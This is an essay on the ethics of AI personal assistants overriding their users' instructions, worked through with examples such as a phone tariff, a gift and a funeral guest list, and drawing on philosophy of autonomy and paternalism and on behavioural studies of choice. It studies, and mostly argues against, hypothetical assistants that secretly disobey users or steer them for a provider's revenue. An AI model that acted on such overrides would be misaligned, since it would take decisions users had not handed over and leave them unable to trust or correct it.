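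The rule also applies only to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec doesn't describe the entire product. A router that picks the model, or a program that ranks merchants, could therefore be designed to raise OpenAI's revenue even while the model strictly followed the rule. OpenAI does promise more broadly there that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't benefit them. It adds that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

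Outsiders could check such a promise without access to the company's code. A tester would send an assistant the same request many times, with the same products at the same prices, and change only which seller pays the provider. If the recommendations changed with the payments, the assistant would be working for someone besides its user. But the tester has to know which sellers pay, which is why Privacy International wants the public to be able to audit how assistants make money.

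## Why a person's own choice matters

Suppose Ana's assistant passes that test. Nobody pays its provider to steer her, and she keeps every dollar it saves. She may still object when it overrides her instruction, and philosophers disagree about what she loses.

Three errands show how an assistant's overrides can differ. Ana asks her assistant to renew her phone plan at $40 a month, and it moves her to a $28 plan with the same network, allowance and contract terms. She asks it to order an old atlas for her husband's birthday, and it orders headphones, which cost less and whose reviews he has been reading. Then her father dies, and she gives it a list of 60 people to invite to the funeral. The caterer charges a higher rate above 50 guests, so the assistant leaves out ten people she hasn't written to in years.

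In each case, the assistant has her instruction and overrides it to save her money. But the third override is far worse than the first, and a good account of the value of choice should explain why.

### Mill and Scanlon on the value of choosing

Philosophers usually discuss this as autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulation and other distorting forces.

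John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known defence of letting people choose for themselves. Mill argues partly that people generally understand their own feelings and circumstances better than outsiders do. His third chapter adds a reason that would apply even if the outsider were very well informed. If a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, Mill writes, his way of arranging his life is the best because it is "his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. Mill was thinking of the plan of a whole life, so his argument applies much more to whom Ana mourns with than to what she pays for her phone.

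T. M. Scanlon's lecture *The Significance of Choice* (1988) gives three reasons for wanting a particular outcome to depend on one's own choice. Choice has instrumental value when people are most likely to get what they will like by deciding for themselves. It has demonstrative value when they want the result to show their own taste, thought or feeling. It has symbolic value when adults ordinarily make such decisions for themselves, so that taking the decision away from someone marks that person as incompetent or as having a lower standing than others.

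Choosing the tariff herself has almost only instrumental value for Ana, and that value depends on who else could choose. A diner who doesn't know the cuisine may do better to let a friend order, and Ana may do better to let software compare tariffs. Her choice of the atlas, however, shows what she has noticed about her husband. He might enjoy the headphones more, but he would be thanking her for an idea that wasn't hers.

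All three values apply to the funeral guest list. Ana knows which of her father's friends mattered to him, the list expresses her family's ties, and the close family customarily decides who comes. The ten people left out will also assume that she didn't want them there.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that an AI system can't literally respect or disrespect a person, because it isn't a moral agent and has no duties. The duties belong to the people who design and use it. On that view, the company slighted Ana when it decided its software could edit her guest list.

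### Sovereignty and authenticity

Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, starts from the common assumption that a life is better for being shaped by the values and choices of the person living it. A person's choices can conflict with their values, so Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over a matter that is one's own to decide. Non-alienation, which this report calls authenticity, is the fit between what happens in a person's life and that person's deep values.

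An override can serve a person's authenticity while violating their sovereignty. Suppose Ana left her uncle off the funeral guest list because they quarrelled at the hospital, though for years she has written to friends that a family should come together at a funeral whatever has happened between them. The assistant invites him anyway, he comes, and she is glad. The day fitted her deepest values better than it would have with her own list, but the assistant took a decision that belonged to her and her family. If it had followed the list, it would have respected her sovereignty, but she might have spent years regretting that she left him out.

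The assistant's natural defence is that Ana would have agreed if it had asked. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch uses the same distinction between authenticity and sovereignty to explain why hypothetical consent sometimes makes a moral difference. It can matter for authenticity, because what Ana would have agreed to is evidence of what she values, but it matters much less for sovereignty, which depends on what she actually decided.

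An intervention may do some damage even if it leaves Ana the final say. Enoch's *How nudging upsets autonomy* considers nudges, which steer people by arranging their options, as when an assistant preselects one of two flights. A good nudge may violate neither sovereignty nor authenticity, since Ana can still pick the other flight and the preselected one may suit her values perfectly. But the nudge breaks the link between the two, because her having the say is no longer the reason the result suits her. Enoch compares this with ideas about knowledge, where someone who guesses right has a true belief but can't take much credit for it.

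It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether a preference is authentic, because people sometimes want things for reasons that are not really their own. A woman whose family taught her that daughters come last may always ask for the cheapest seat for herself. Enoch argues that preferences shaped by injustice lack some autonomy, which affects the reasons against interfering with them. Enoch draws only tentative political conclusions from this, partly because sovereignty has value of its own. An assistant has even more reason for caution, since a request for a cheap seat looks the same whatever its history.

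### Groll on the will

Suppose two assistants both renew Ana's $40 phone tariff, as she asked. The first does so because it has calculated that switching would save her $144 a year but that her annoyance would outweigh the saving. The second does so because she said so and it is her phone. Although the result is the same, only the second assistant treats her decision as settling the matter.

Daniel Groll draws this distinction in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012). A person's will can be "substantively decisive", meaning that it happens to outweigh the other considerations about her good, or "structurally decisive", meaning that it takes their place. Groll holds that a competent person is entitled to have her will treated as structurally decisive in matters that are hers to decide. This resembles Joseph Raz's view that a binding directive replaces the reasons behind it. The first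 assistant only weighs the user's choice against other considerations, so it switches her tariff if the saving later rises to $300 a year. The second still doesn't, though it may well tell her about the offer.

Groll claims only that Ana's will displaces considerations about her own good, not the claims of other people, so it would not entitle her to run her air conditioner through a grid emergency. The funeral is also not hers alone, because her mother may want a say in the list. That limits Ana's authority over the funeral but does not give the assistant any.

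The accounts give different answers about what each override damages:

| Account | Phone tariff | Gift | Funeral list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's "own mode" | Very little | A small part of how she conducts her marriage | An important part of how she lives |
| Scanlon's three values | Nothing, if the assistant compares tariffs well | Mainly the demonstrative value | All three values |
| Authenticity | Nothing, if the new tariff suits her values | The fit with her values, if choosing the gift herself mattered to her | The fit with her values, if the ten guests mattered to her |
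| Sovereignty | Her say over her contract | Her say over what she gives | Her family's say over who comes |
| Groll on the will | The standing of her decision | The standing of her decision | The standing of her decision, where it was hers to make |

On all these accounts, something is wrong with the funeral override, at least if the ten guests mattered, but they differ on the tariff. Someone who relies on Scanlon or on authenticity may find no loss there, whereas for Groll the assistant has wronged the user even if she ends up $144 richer. But Groll's account can't explain why the funeral override is so much worse if every override fails to treat a decision as settled. The accounts work better together, because sovereignty and Groll's argument establish whose decision it was, and Mill and Scanlon help explain how much it matters that somebody else made it.

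### Trivial choices and the choice to delegate

Many people will feel that talk of sovereignty is out of proportion to a phone bill. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that violations of autonomy matter less when little is at stake, and they regard respect for autonomy as an important duty that more important ones can override. They cite the philosopher Charles Taylor, who contrasts restrictions on religious freedom, which are a serious matter, with red lights, which interfere with drivers but hardly violate their autonomy.

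Unlike the tariff switch, a red light binds everybody and protects other people. But the main point seems right, and the tariff override is only a minor problem for Ana.

Even if the choice of tariff is trivial, Ana also chose how much of the errand to leave to the assistant when she handed it over. Laitinen and Sahlgren count consenting to guidance by others among the things people govern for themselves, and they treat exercising autonomy, and not only having the capacity for it, as part of autonomy. Delegating is one way to exercise it. When the assistant switches the tariff, it undoes both of Ana's choices, and the second was not trivial, because she makes it about every errand she hands over.

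Even small overrides can make an assistant much less useful. Suppose it handles 20 errands a week for a user and departs from her instructions on one of them to get a better result. Unless it tells her which one, she has to check all 20 to be sure she got what she asked for.

The same reply shows when switching would be fine. If Ana had said "keep me on whatever is cheapest", moving her to the $28 tariff would carry out her choice. So the reply supports letting people delegate trivial decisions in bulk on terms they set, but not letting the assistant set those terms itself.

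### Danaher on harmless outsourcing

If delegation can express autonomy, handing over many tasks need not diminish anyone. Danaher comes close to this view in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*. After examining the usual objections, Danaher concludes that none of them rules out using an assistant, though several describe real risks.

Danaher's central distinction is between tasks that people value for the result and tasks that they value doing themselves. People divide a restaurant bill, for example, to find out what each person owes, not because they enjoy arithmetic. Danaher was bad at budgeting and started saving more money after a bank began to categorise his spending automatically. He no longer tries to keep track of it in his head, but he thinks he is better off because he never enjoyed the task and hardly needs the skill. Outsourcing can also help people who are short of money or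 time, since scarcity takes up attention they could use elsewhere.

Personal messages are a harder case. The philosopher Evan Selinger objects to apps that send affectionate texts on a user's behalf, because such a text is valuable partly because the sender was thinking of the recipient at that moment. Danaher accepts this for some messages but not for others. A text saying that the sender has arrived safely only has to be true. Against critics of automation, Danaher also points out that people often answer "I love you" without thinking, and few object. By these tests, Ana can safely let the assistant choose the tariff but should choose the gift herself, at least in most years.

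He says a person facing too many options may choose better if an assistant filters them, but she should think about the motives of the company that built it. He doesn't think AI assistants pose a unique threat to autonomy, because churches, states and advertisers have long shaped what people want.

An override differs from the cases above because the assistant takes a decision that Ana didn't hand over. Danaher says that people should not feel helpless, because they can use their own judgement to veto an assistant's influence or to stop using it. But an assistant that overrides Ana has disregarded her veto, and if it does so secretly, she won't know that she has a reason to stop using it. Danaher's case for harmless outsourcing is good, but it doesn't extend to an assistant that disobeys.

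### Lost skills and borrowed values

Mill thought that people develop judgement only by choosing, much as they develop muscles only by using them. This is a reason to worry about delegating choices at all, and some evidence supports it. Danaher describes an experiment in which people solved a logic puzzle about ferrying missionaries across a river. Those whose software showed them the permissible moves were faster at first, but those without prompts later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better after eight months.

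*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects similar findings. Financial professionals who relied more on decision-support systems reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. In another study, students gave better feedback on each other's work with prompts from an AI tool, but their feedback got significantly worse when the tool was removed. People may also lose their sense of when to trust their own judgment, which makes them slower to reject bad advice.

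Buijsman and colleagues don't object to every such loss. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may not mind if she produces better code with an assistant. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and form their own values. Ana loses little if she forgets how to compare phone tariffs. But if she stops noticing what her husband likes, her marriage may suffer in a way no assistant can make up for.

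Buijsman and colleagues also fear that people will absorb values from an AI system without noticing. In one experiment they describe, participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased to one side. Their posts tended to follow the bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the bias detected it, and only 30% of those who disagreed with it did. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can't judge whether a change in their values is authentic unless they can become aware of it.

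This evidence comes from studies of essays, medical images and office work, mostly over short periods. Buijsman and colleagues expect small shifts to build up over years of use, but they have not shown this. An obedient assistant could also cause many of the same losses.

Overriding users would probably make their choices worse. If the assistant quietly moves Ana to the $28 tariff, she never learns that she was overpaying, which a one-line message would have told her. An assistant that keeps choosing the cheaper gift may also lead her to think of gifts in terms of price. Her later instructions will then reflect that habit, and the record will seem to show that the assistant understood her all along.

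### What people pay to keep a decision

Philosophers can argue that deciding for oneself has value apart from the result, but it is hard to test whether people act as if it does, because someone who insists on deciding may simply expect to choose better. For *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment that separates these two motives. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) describe how it works in a replication with the same title.

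Participants play in pairs, a principal and an agent. Whoever has the right to decide chooses between two projects and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The principal has this right at first and sets a minimum effort. If the agent's chosen effort reaches that minimum, the right passes to the agent.

In one of the ten games, a successful project pays the principal 180 points if it is the one she prefers and 140 if it is the one the agent prefers. A failed project pays 100. An effort of *e* gives an *e*% chance of success and costs *e*²/100 points. If she keeps the decision, her best effort is 40, which costs 16 points, so her expected earnings are 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116 points. If the agent decides and picks the project it prefers, she pays nothing for effort and expects 100 + 0.4*e*, which is also 116 when *e* is 40.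 A principal who cared only about her expected earnings would therefore set the minimum effort she requires from the agent at 40. If she sets it at 70, she turns down offers worth almost 128 points to keep a decision worth 116, as though deciding were worth about 12 points to her, or 10%.

Real principals may also dislike risk or care what the agent earns. So in the second part of the experiment, each principal faced pairs of lotteries with no decision attached. One lottery had the same odds and payoffs for both people as her own earlier decision. The other matched the worst delegation she had been willing to accept. For each, she stated the smallest certain payment she would take instead. If she valued the delegation lottery more, she must have demanded extra to give up the decision, and the difference between the two payments measures how much.

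In the original experiment, the gap averaged 16.7% of the value of the lottery that matched keeping control. Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 principals in Cologne and got 17.0%. They also tested 30 two-person teams, whose gap averaged 17.6%. The average was 38.7% in the nine teams where someone felt excluded or gave up during the discussions, and 8.6% in the other 21. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that teams with friction over who decides are more attached to deciding.

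Researchers have also looked for the motive behind this effect. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, found the effect in both France and Japan. Of three possible motives they tested, the desires for power, for independence from others and for self-reliance, only the last was significant. A Hamburg doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), linked the effect to a preference for self-determination and found no significant role for aversion to paternalism. In the original game, however, the decision passed to an agent only on the principal's own terms, so the game is weak evidence of how people would react if someone ignored their wishes, even with good intentions.

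A newer method gives a smaller figure. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, first found two lotteries that each participant valued equally, so choosing between them brought no material benefit. They then measured how much the participant would pay to choose personally instead of letting another person do it. Across 1,422 people, the average was 5% of the lottery's expected value. About 54% would pay to keep the choice, 27% would pay to give it up, and 19% would pay for neither.

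In a follow-up with 195 people, the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, and the average payment fell from 67 points to 33. People may therefore be paying partly to avoid having another person decide for them. These experiments don't show whether users see an AI assistant as more like another person or more like a coin toss.

How much people want to choose for themselves also varies by country and task. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that this preference was widespread in nine countries but differed starkly between them. In *The Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde let a large German sample either take a preselected lottery or choose between two others. Participants tended to prefer the preselected lottery, and on average they would have paid to avoid the extra choice.

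A provider would have poor grounds for treating the 17% as a price and letting its assistant override users whenever the saving is larger. Under that rule, the assistant could put Ana on the one-stop flight, since the $160 saving is 38% of the $420 fare. Groll would object that this makes her will one more factor to outweigh. The experiments give another reason against the rule, because participants stated their own terms for giving up a decision, and those terms differed widely. Someone who would pay to avoid choosing can hand the choice over, but Ana asked for the direct flight, so she had already decided to make this choice herself.

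## The argument for overriding a mistaken user

Ana has the right to choose for herself, but she can still choose badly, and a friend who saw her about to waste $160 might feel he ought to step in. Philosophers call it paternalism when someone interferes with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good. They disagree about when it is justified, and much of the disagreement is about which kinds of mistakes justify it.

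### Dworkin's three conditions

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or in some way promote the person's interests, values or good.

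Booking Ana on the $260 flight to save her money meets all three conditions. Booking it to earn a commission fails the third, but that doesn't excuse the booking, since nobody was trying to help her. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong, because people often act from mixed motives. A provider might earn a commission on a flight that it also thought was best for Ana.

Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, rejects a provider's possible reply that its users consented to everything when they installed the assistant. A woman who lets a friend make suggestions about her life can still complain if he hides good options from her because he thinks they would harm her. Similarly, a person who installs a health app has not agreed to every omission from its food suggestions, especially if she doesn't know that it leaves any foods out.

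Dworkin uses an example from Mill to distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. A man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody nearby can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

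Weak paternalism corrects only the means to a person's own ends, while strong paternalism may also interfere with the ends. Kühler imagines a friend who orders a taxi for someone because the bus would get her to a concert late, which is weak paternalism. It would be strong paternalism if the friend kept her from going because he thought the concert was a waste of her time.

The two distinctions are independent. Suppose a driver prefers safety to convenience but knowingly leaves her seat belt off. Making her wear it is weak paternalism, because safety is her own goal, but it is also hard paternalism, because she understands the risk.

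Ana's request for the direct flight can therefore lead to very different kinds of interference, depending on why she made it:

| Ana's reason for choosing the direct flight | What the assistant does | Kind of interference |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the lowest fare and wrongly thinks direct flights are cheaper | Books the one-stop flight | Weak, but more than a soft paternalist would allow, since it could have told her |
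| She knows both fares and would pay $60 to avoid an hour of travel | Books the one-stop flight because she ought to save more | Strong and hard |
| She has set herself a limit of $300, knows the fare is $420 and gives in to temptation | Books the one-stop flight | Weak and hard, if the limit is what she really wants |
| She was half asleep and may have tapped the wrong flight | Holds the booking until she confirms it | Soft |
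| Her employer is paying and she wants to arrive rested | Books the one-stop flight to save the employer money | Not paternalism |

The third case is the most debatable, because Ana wants two things and somebody has to decide which one is her goal. The override helps her keep the limit if she still sees it as a rule she is breaking, but if she set it in a gloomy mood last month and has since changed her mind, the override enforces a rule she no longer accepts.

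An assistant might not be able to make these distinctions. Kühler argues that a health app's influence is neither weak nor strong paternalism, because the app has only one goal and can't distinguish a user who wants health for its own sake from one who wants it as a means to something else. An assistant built only to minimise spending would have the same defect, and would book the one-stop flight whatever Ana's reasons were.

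### The argument in four premises

The case for letting an assistant override its user has four premises:

1. People often choose badly by their own lights.
2. The assistant would choose better.
3. The gain outweighs the interference.
4. No gentler means would do as well.

If all four are true of a decision, the assistant may override the user. The phrase "by their own lights" restricts the argument to weak paternalism, so it does not support an assistant that books the cheap flight because Ana ought to be thriftier. The restriction makes the argument much more plausible, since almost everyone can remember a purchase that defeated its own purpose.

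### Forty drug plans

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from older Americans choosing prescription drug insurance. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65, introduced this cover in 2006 as Part D, which private insurers provide. A typical person could choose from more than 40 stand-alone drug plans.

Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, studied how 477,393 people chose insurance plans for prescription drugs. They used records of the drugs each person took to calculate what that person would have paid under the other plans available locally. Only 12.2% had chosen the cheapest plan, and on average people could have saved 30.9% of their total spending on premiums and drugs. A more expensive plan can be worth having if it protects against a year of unusually high drug costs, but over 70% could have paid less without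 taking on more risk.

The study also found patterns in the mistakes. People gave much more weight to the premium than to what they could expect to pay at the pharmacy. They also valued a plan's features whether or not they would benefit from them. For example, some plans covered the "donut hole", a range of drug spending for which the standard plan paid nothing. This cover is worth far more to someone with high drug bills, yet about 10% of people bought it at nearly every level of spending. Abaluck and Gruber estimated that people would have been 27% better off if they had all chosen rationally.

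Other economists objected to the word "mistakes". Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber*, wrote that the two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about how to interpret them. Abaluck and Gruber compared people's choices with a formula for what they want from a plan, and counted any departure from it as an error. But a widow might pay extra to stay with the insurer that treated her husband well, and they would count her choice as an error because their formula leaves out her reason.

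Ketcham and colleagues calculate that about two thirds of the original loss comes from treating everything the researchers couldn't observe as a mistake. They also point out that the results vary implausibly by region. In and around Minnesota, people seemed to give a dollar of premium 1.1 times the weight of a dollar spent at the pharmacy, which is nearly right, but in and around Massachusetts they seemed to give it 12.3 times the weight.

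Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in a reply to their critics, argue that the critics' tests inherently tend to miss mistakes. They have a point, because almost any choice can look reasonable if one allows for enough hidden reasons. But their own estimate of the loss also depends heavily on what they assume about such reasons. According to Ketcham and colleagues, it falls from 19.6% of costs to 9.4%, or $134, if preferences for particular brands and other unobserved features count as genuine.

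So the first premise is true, but the mistakes are probably smaller than the early figures suggested. People also make them outside drug plans and after the first year of a new programme. Abaluck and Gruber, in *When Less is More*, found that the average school district employee in Oregon could save $600 by switching to a cheaper health plan. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *The Downside of More*, note that researchers have repeatedly found people choosing "dominated" plans, which are worse than an available alternative on every measured count.

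An assistant that compares prices is in much the same position as these economists. It can calculate what Ana would save, but if she has a reason she hasn't told it about, her choice will look like a mistake.

### Raz on following someone who knows better

Suppose the assistant would choose better than Ana. Joseph Raz tries to explain what follows in his theory of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. Placani (2021) sets out his answer as two conditions in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

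Under the first condition, the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate only if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the second, an authority has no claim to obedience on matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, even if the authority would choose better.

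Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The board probably knows more than the members about running a marina, and a member who doesn't care about water toys loses little by letting it decide. But if the decision were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over it, however good its judgement.

These conditions fit the earlier examples well. Software that knows a user's prescriptions could easily compare 40 drug plans better than she could, and few people regard that comparison as an important part of their lives. The guest list for a father's funeral falls under the exception, so an assistant would have no authority over the list even if it could predict perfectly which guests the family would be glad to see.

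But Raz's theory explains when Ana should accept someone else's direction. An assistant that overrides her spends her money without directing her to do anything. She may be making a mistake if she doesn't follow advice she ought to follow, but we need a further argument to show that the assistant may act for her. Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Ana can't judge the record of an assistant that overrides her in secret.

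Another problem is that the second premise should compare the assistant with Ana after she has heard what it knows, not with a person choosing alone, as the Medicare pensioners mostly did. The assistant can tell her about the fares, so she would have its information as well as her own knowledge of how much she hates airports. Whether an assistant can ever predict her wishes well enough to choose better than she would with both is a separate empirical question.

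There may sometimes be no definite answer to whether the third premise is true. Placani argues that deciding well and deciding for oneself may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared on a common scale. This seems too pessimistic about small purchases, since people make the comparison every day when they ask a friend to order for them. It is more convincing for a choice like where to live. An assistant that found Ana a flat with $200 less rent could not weigh that saving against the value of choosing her own home and act on the result.

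### Conly's defence of coercion

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) defends paternalism by drawing on psychological research showing that people reason badly about the means to their own ends, and that learning about these errors doesn't reliably prevent them. A smoker may want above all to see her grandchildren grow up, and still smoke. Conly questions whether letting her continue is respectful, and argues that governments should sometimes remove the bad option, for example by banning cigarettes.

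Conly supports a ban only if the behaviour conflicts with people's own long-term ends, the ban works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it is the most efficient way of getting the result. The drawbacks include the frustration of people who can't do what they want. These conditions closely resemble the four premises, so anyone who accepts Conly's argument has a reason to take the case for overriding seriously.

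Supporters of this argument can also answer the complaint that paternalism is insulting. Everyone makes these errors, including the people who write the laws, so a law that protects everyone from them doesn't single anybody out as stupid.

Conly's argument is strongest when nearly everyone shares the goal, such as staying alive, and the ban is a public law. Citizens can read such a law, argue about it and vote for people who will repeal it. When an assistant replaces Ana's flight, it applies a rule to her alone, perhaps without telling her that the rule exists, and she has no vote on the provider's rules. Thrift is also a much less common goal than staying alive.

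Her argument better supports changing the menu of options. Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets*, found that restricting the number of plans significantly reduced people's costs, because the larger menus contained worse plans on average. A regulator could openly remove plans that are bad for nearly everyone. In a survey that their Medicare study cites, 60% of older people agreed that Medicare should select a handful of plans that meet certain standards to make choosing easier.

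### Nudges and their critics

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed nudges as a milder form of paternalism. By their definition, a nudge may not forbid any option or significantly change its cost. For example, an employer may enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them opt out, or a cafeteria may put fruit at eye level.

Thaler and Sunstein make a good case for nudging. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, which will influence the customers, so she may as well help them get what they want. The nudge serves the customers' own ends as they see them, and they can still take whatever they prefer. An assistant also has to list flights in some order. If Ana usually chooses the cheapest acceptable flight, listing it first will usually save her time, and she will lose a few seconds when she wants a different one.

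Critics reply that many nudges work only because people don't notice them, or because people reason badly. Someone who stays in a pension because she never looked at the form gets a good result without seeing any reason for it. But telling people about a nudge may barely weaken it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loewenstein and colleagues found that a default in end-of-life care was no less effective when people knew that someone had chosen it for the effect defaults usually have. An assistant could therefore write "cheapest first, because you usually pick it" above a list of options, and the order would probably influence the user almost as much.

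Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disputes that nudges are inevitable. Options can have an order that nobody designed to influence anyone, just as many old cities have a layout that nobody planned. He adds that reliable framing effects are hard to find and that some diminish with experience. He worries more about nudging by AI systems, because a few systems could steer the judgement of very large numbers of people, which he calls a kind of "soft totalitarianism". Ordering a list of flights is far from that, but an assistant could learn which arrangement works on each user, whereas a cafeteria manager arranges one counter for everybody.

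None of this supports an override. Thaler and Sunstein's defence depends on the person being free to choose otherwise, and Ana uses that freedom when she asks for the direct flight.

### The insult in taking over

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong think Dworkin's first condition emphasises the wrong thing. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Shiffrin describes paternalism as substituting one's own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter within that person's control, because one thinks one's own is better. Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) similarly defines paternalism by a negative judgement about someone's ability to run her own life. He argues that acting on this judgement wrongs a competent adult by treating her as though she lacked an ability that gives her equal standing with others.

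On these views, the insult doesn't depend on how much freedom Ana loses. Even if she would never have looked at the cheaper flight again, she might resent the assumption that she couldn't be trusted to buy a ticket.

Conly would answer that people do have poor judgement about many things, and that acting on the truth is no insult. But although an accountant can believe that a client is hopeless with money and politely tell her so, moving her savings to another bank against her instructions is different. Shiffrin and Quong object to his acting on his opinion in this way, even if it is correct.

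For Quong, the negative judgement concerns how well a person would decide *if she had the relevant information*. If the assistant acts because it knows that the airline has just cancelled Ana's direct flight and she doesn't, that implies nothing about her competence. But an assistant that only has better information can usually pass it on. If it overrides her instead, the provider needs some other reason for not telling her, and the provider probably expects her to decide badly even when she knows the facts.

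Shiffrin and Quong were writing about people, and it isn't obvious that software can insult anybody. Kühler accepts that AI systems have no intentions but thinks goal-directed behaviour is enough for paternalism. He compares an app to an older child whose parents have told her to look after her brother. Although the parents gave the order, she is also being paternalistic when she interferes with him. The comparison works for control but less well for insult because, as far as anyone knows, an app cannot look down on its user the way a child can look down on her brother.

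The insult could instead come from the provider's managers, as in Laitinen and Sahlgren's account, if they decided that the assistant may disregard instructions whenever it finds a saving. An insult is harder to find if the habit emerged from training without anyone choosing it. But once the managers learn of the habit, leaving it in place is their decision.

An override can be wrong even if it insults nobody, because Ana still loses her say over her own trip. The coin-toss experiment described earlier suggests that an override may be easier to bear when no person is doing the insulting, but this does not make it acceptable.

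### Why the assistant can usually just ask

Mill's man on the bridge is a good example because nobody can speak to him. But an assistant can write to its user, "The one-stop flight is $160 cheaper but takes five hours longer. Do you still want the direct one?" and wait for an answer. The fourth premise is therefore false for most decisions about cost.

Defenders of overriding can point out that people often ignore good advice. In a randomised trial in Abaluck and Gruber's study of health plans, decision-support software had little effect on what people chose, largely because they avoided its recommendations. An assistant that only recommends may therefore save its users very little.

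Another experiment, by Kling and colleagues, had a better result. They gave Medicare patients the relative costs of the available plans, calculated from the drugs each patient had taken. Abaluck and Gruber report that these patients were more likely to switch plans and tended to end up with lower costs. So good advice can work, though a provider shouldn't assume that its own advice will.

The phrase "as well" in the fourth premise is also ambiguous. If it means saving as much money, asking does worse than overriding whenever the user says no. But the first premise is about people's own ends, and an informed refusal is good evidence of those ends. If Ana reads the message and still wants the direct flight, she most likely cares more about the five hours than the assistant assumed. Overriding her after that would be hard paternalism, and very possibly strong paternalism too.

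An assistant can also ask questions to help the user think through a choice, not only to offer her a saving. Koralus wants AI systems to ask such questions, as Socrates did, instead of steering people towards an answer. Someone choosing a drug plan might learn more from "Do you expect to take the same medicines next year?" than from a list that ranks the cheapest plan first.

Sometimes the assistant can't reach its user before an offer expires, but a missed saving is rarely serious enough to justify ignoring her instruction. If something has happened that she clearly didn't foresee, such as the direct fare jumping to $1,900, the assistant can hold the booking until she replies. Holding the booking is closer to what the soft paternalist does on the bridge than to an override, provided she never told the assistant to buy at any price.

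### Users with reduced capacity

Asking doesn't solve the problem for some users. Victor, an imaginary widower with dementia, orders the same $90 shoes every Monday. His assistant tells him that he already has four pairs. He thanks it, forgets the message and confirms the order. In his case the first premise looks true, and the fourth may be too. Quong's objection is also much weaker here, because a judgement that Victor can't manage this decision may be correct.

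*Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, by London, Razin and colleagues, describes a related problem for people with mild cognitive impairment. To get much from current assistants, these users have to anticipate what they will need, make a plan and set up the assistant to carry it out, but those are the abilities they are losing. An assistant that acted without being asked would spare them this effort, but they would then have to check its work, which can be just as hard. Relatives can help, though not everyone has relatives nearby, and some people find their help intrusive.

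Reduced capacity doesn't give an assistant general permission to take over. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 defines capacity in relation to a particular decision, so Victor might be unable to manage his savings but able to choose his lunch. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, requires others to try all practicable ways of helping them decide, and doesn't allow an unwise decision alone to count as proof of incapacity. Four pairs of shoes are a reason to look into Victor's situation, but they don't establish which decisions he can make.

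Age is an even worse guide. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Paternalistic AI* describes a 30-year-old who sets off an alarm to her family by staying too long in the bath. When she pours a glass of wine, her digital assistant threatens to notify her doctor. Most readers will find this intolerable, and the article asks whether they would feel the same if she were 80. In the Medicare research, *Heterogeneity in Choice Inconsistencies Among the Elderly* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2011) found surprisingly little variation in people's mistakes by age. A provider that gave its assistant more power over its oldest customers would mostly override people who choose about as well as other pensioners.

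London and colleagues argue that an assistant with access to the most private parts of someone's life should act as a fiduciary, bound to serve that person's interests. This rules out some business models, because a provider that earns money on every sale has a reason to overlook that Victor is buying a fifth pair of shoes.

The assistant should help Victor in ways that leave as much of the decision to him as possible. It could show him a photograph of the shoes in his cupboard, or choose a shop that accepts returns. If that fails, it could hold the order and contact someone chosen by Victor, or appointed by a court, to help with his money. That person may tell the assistant to cancel repeat orders, and it would then be acting on human authority. If he has no such person, the provider has a stronger case for letting the assistant hold a fifth identical order than it had for letting it change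 Ana's flight. The assistant should still tell Victor what it has done, even if it has to tell him again the following Monday.

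## Whether an assistant can know its user well enough to disobey

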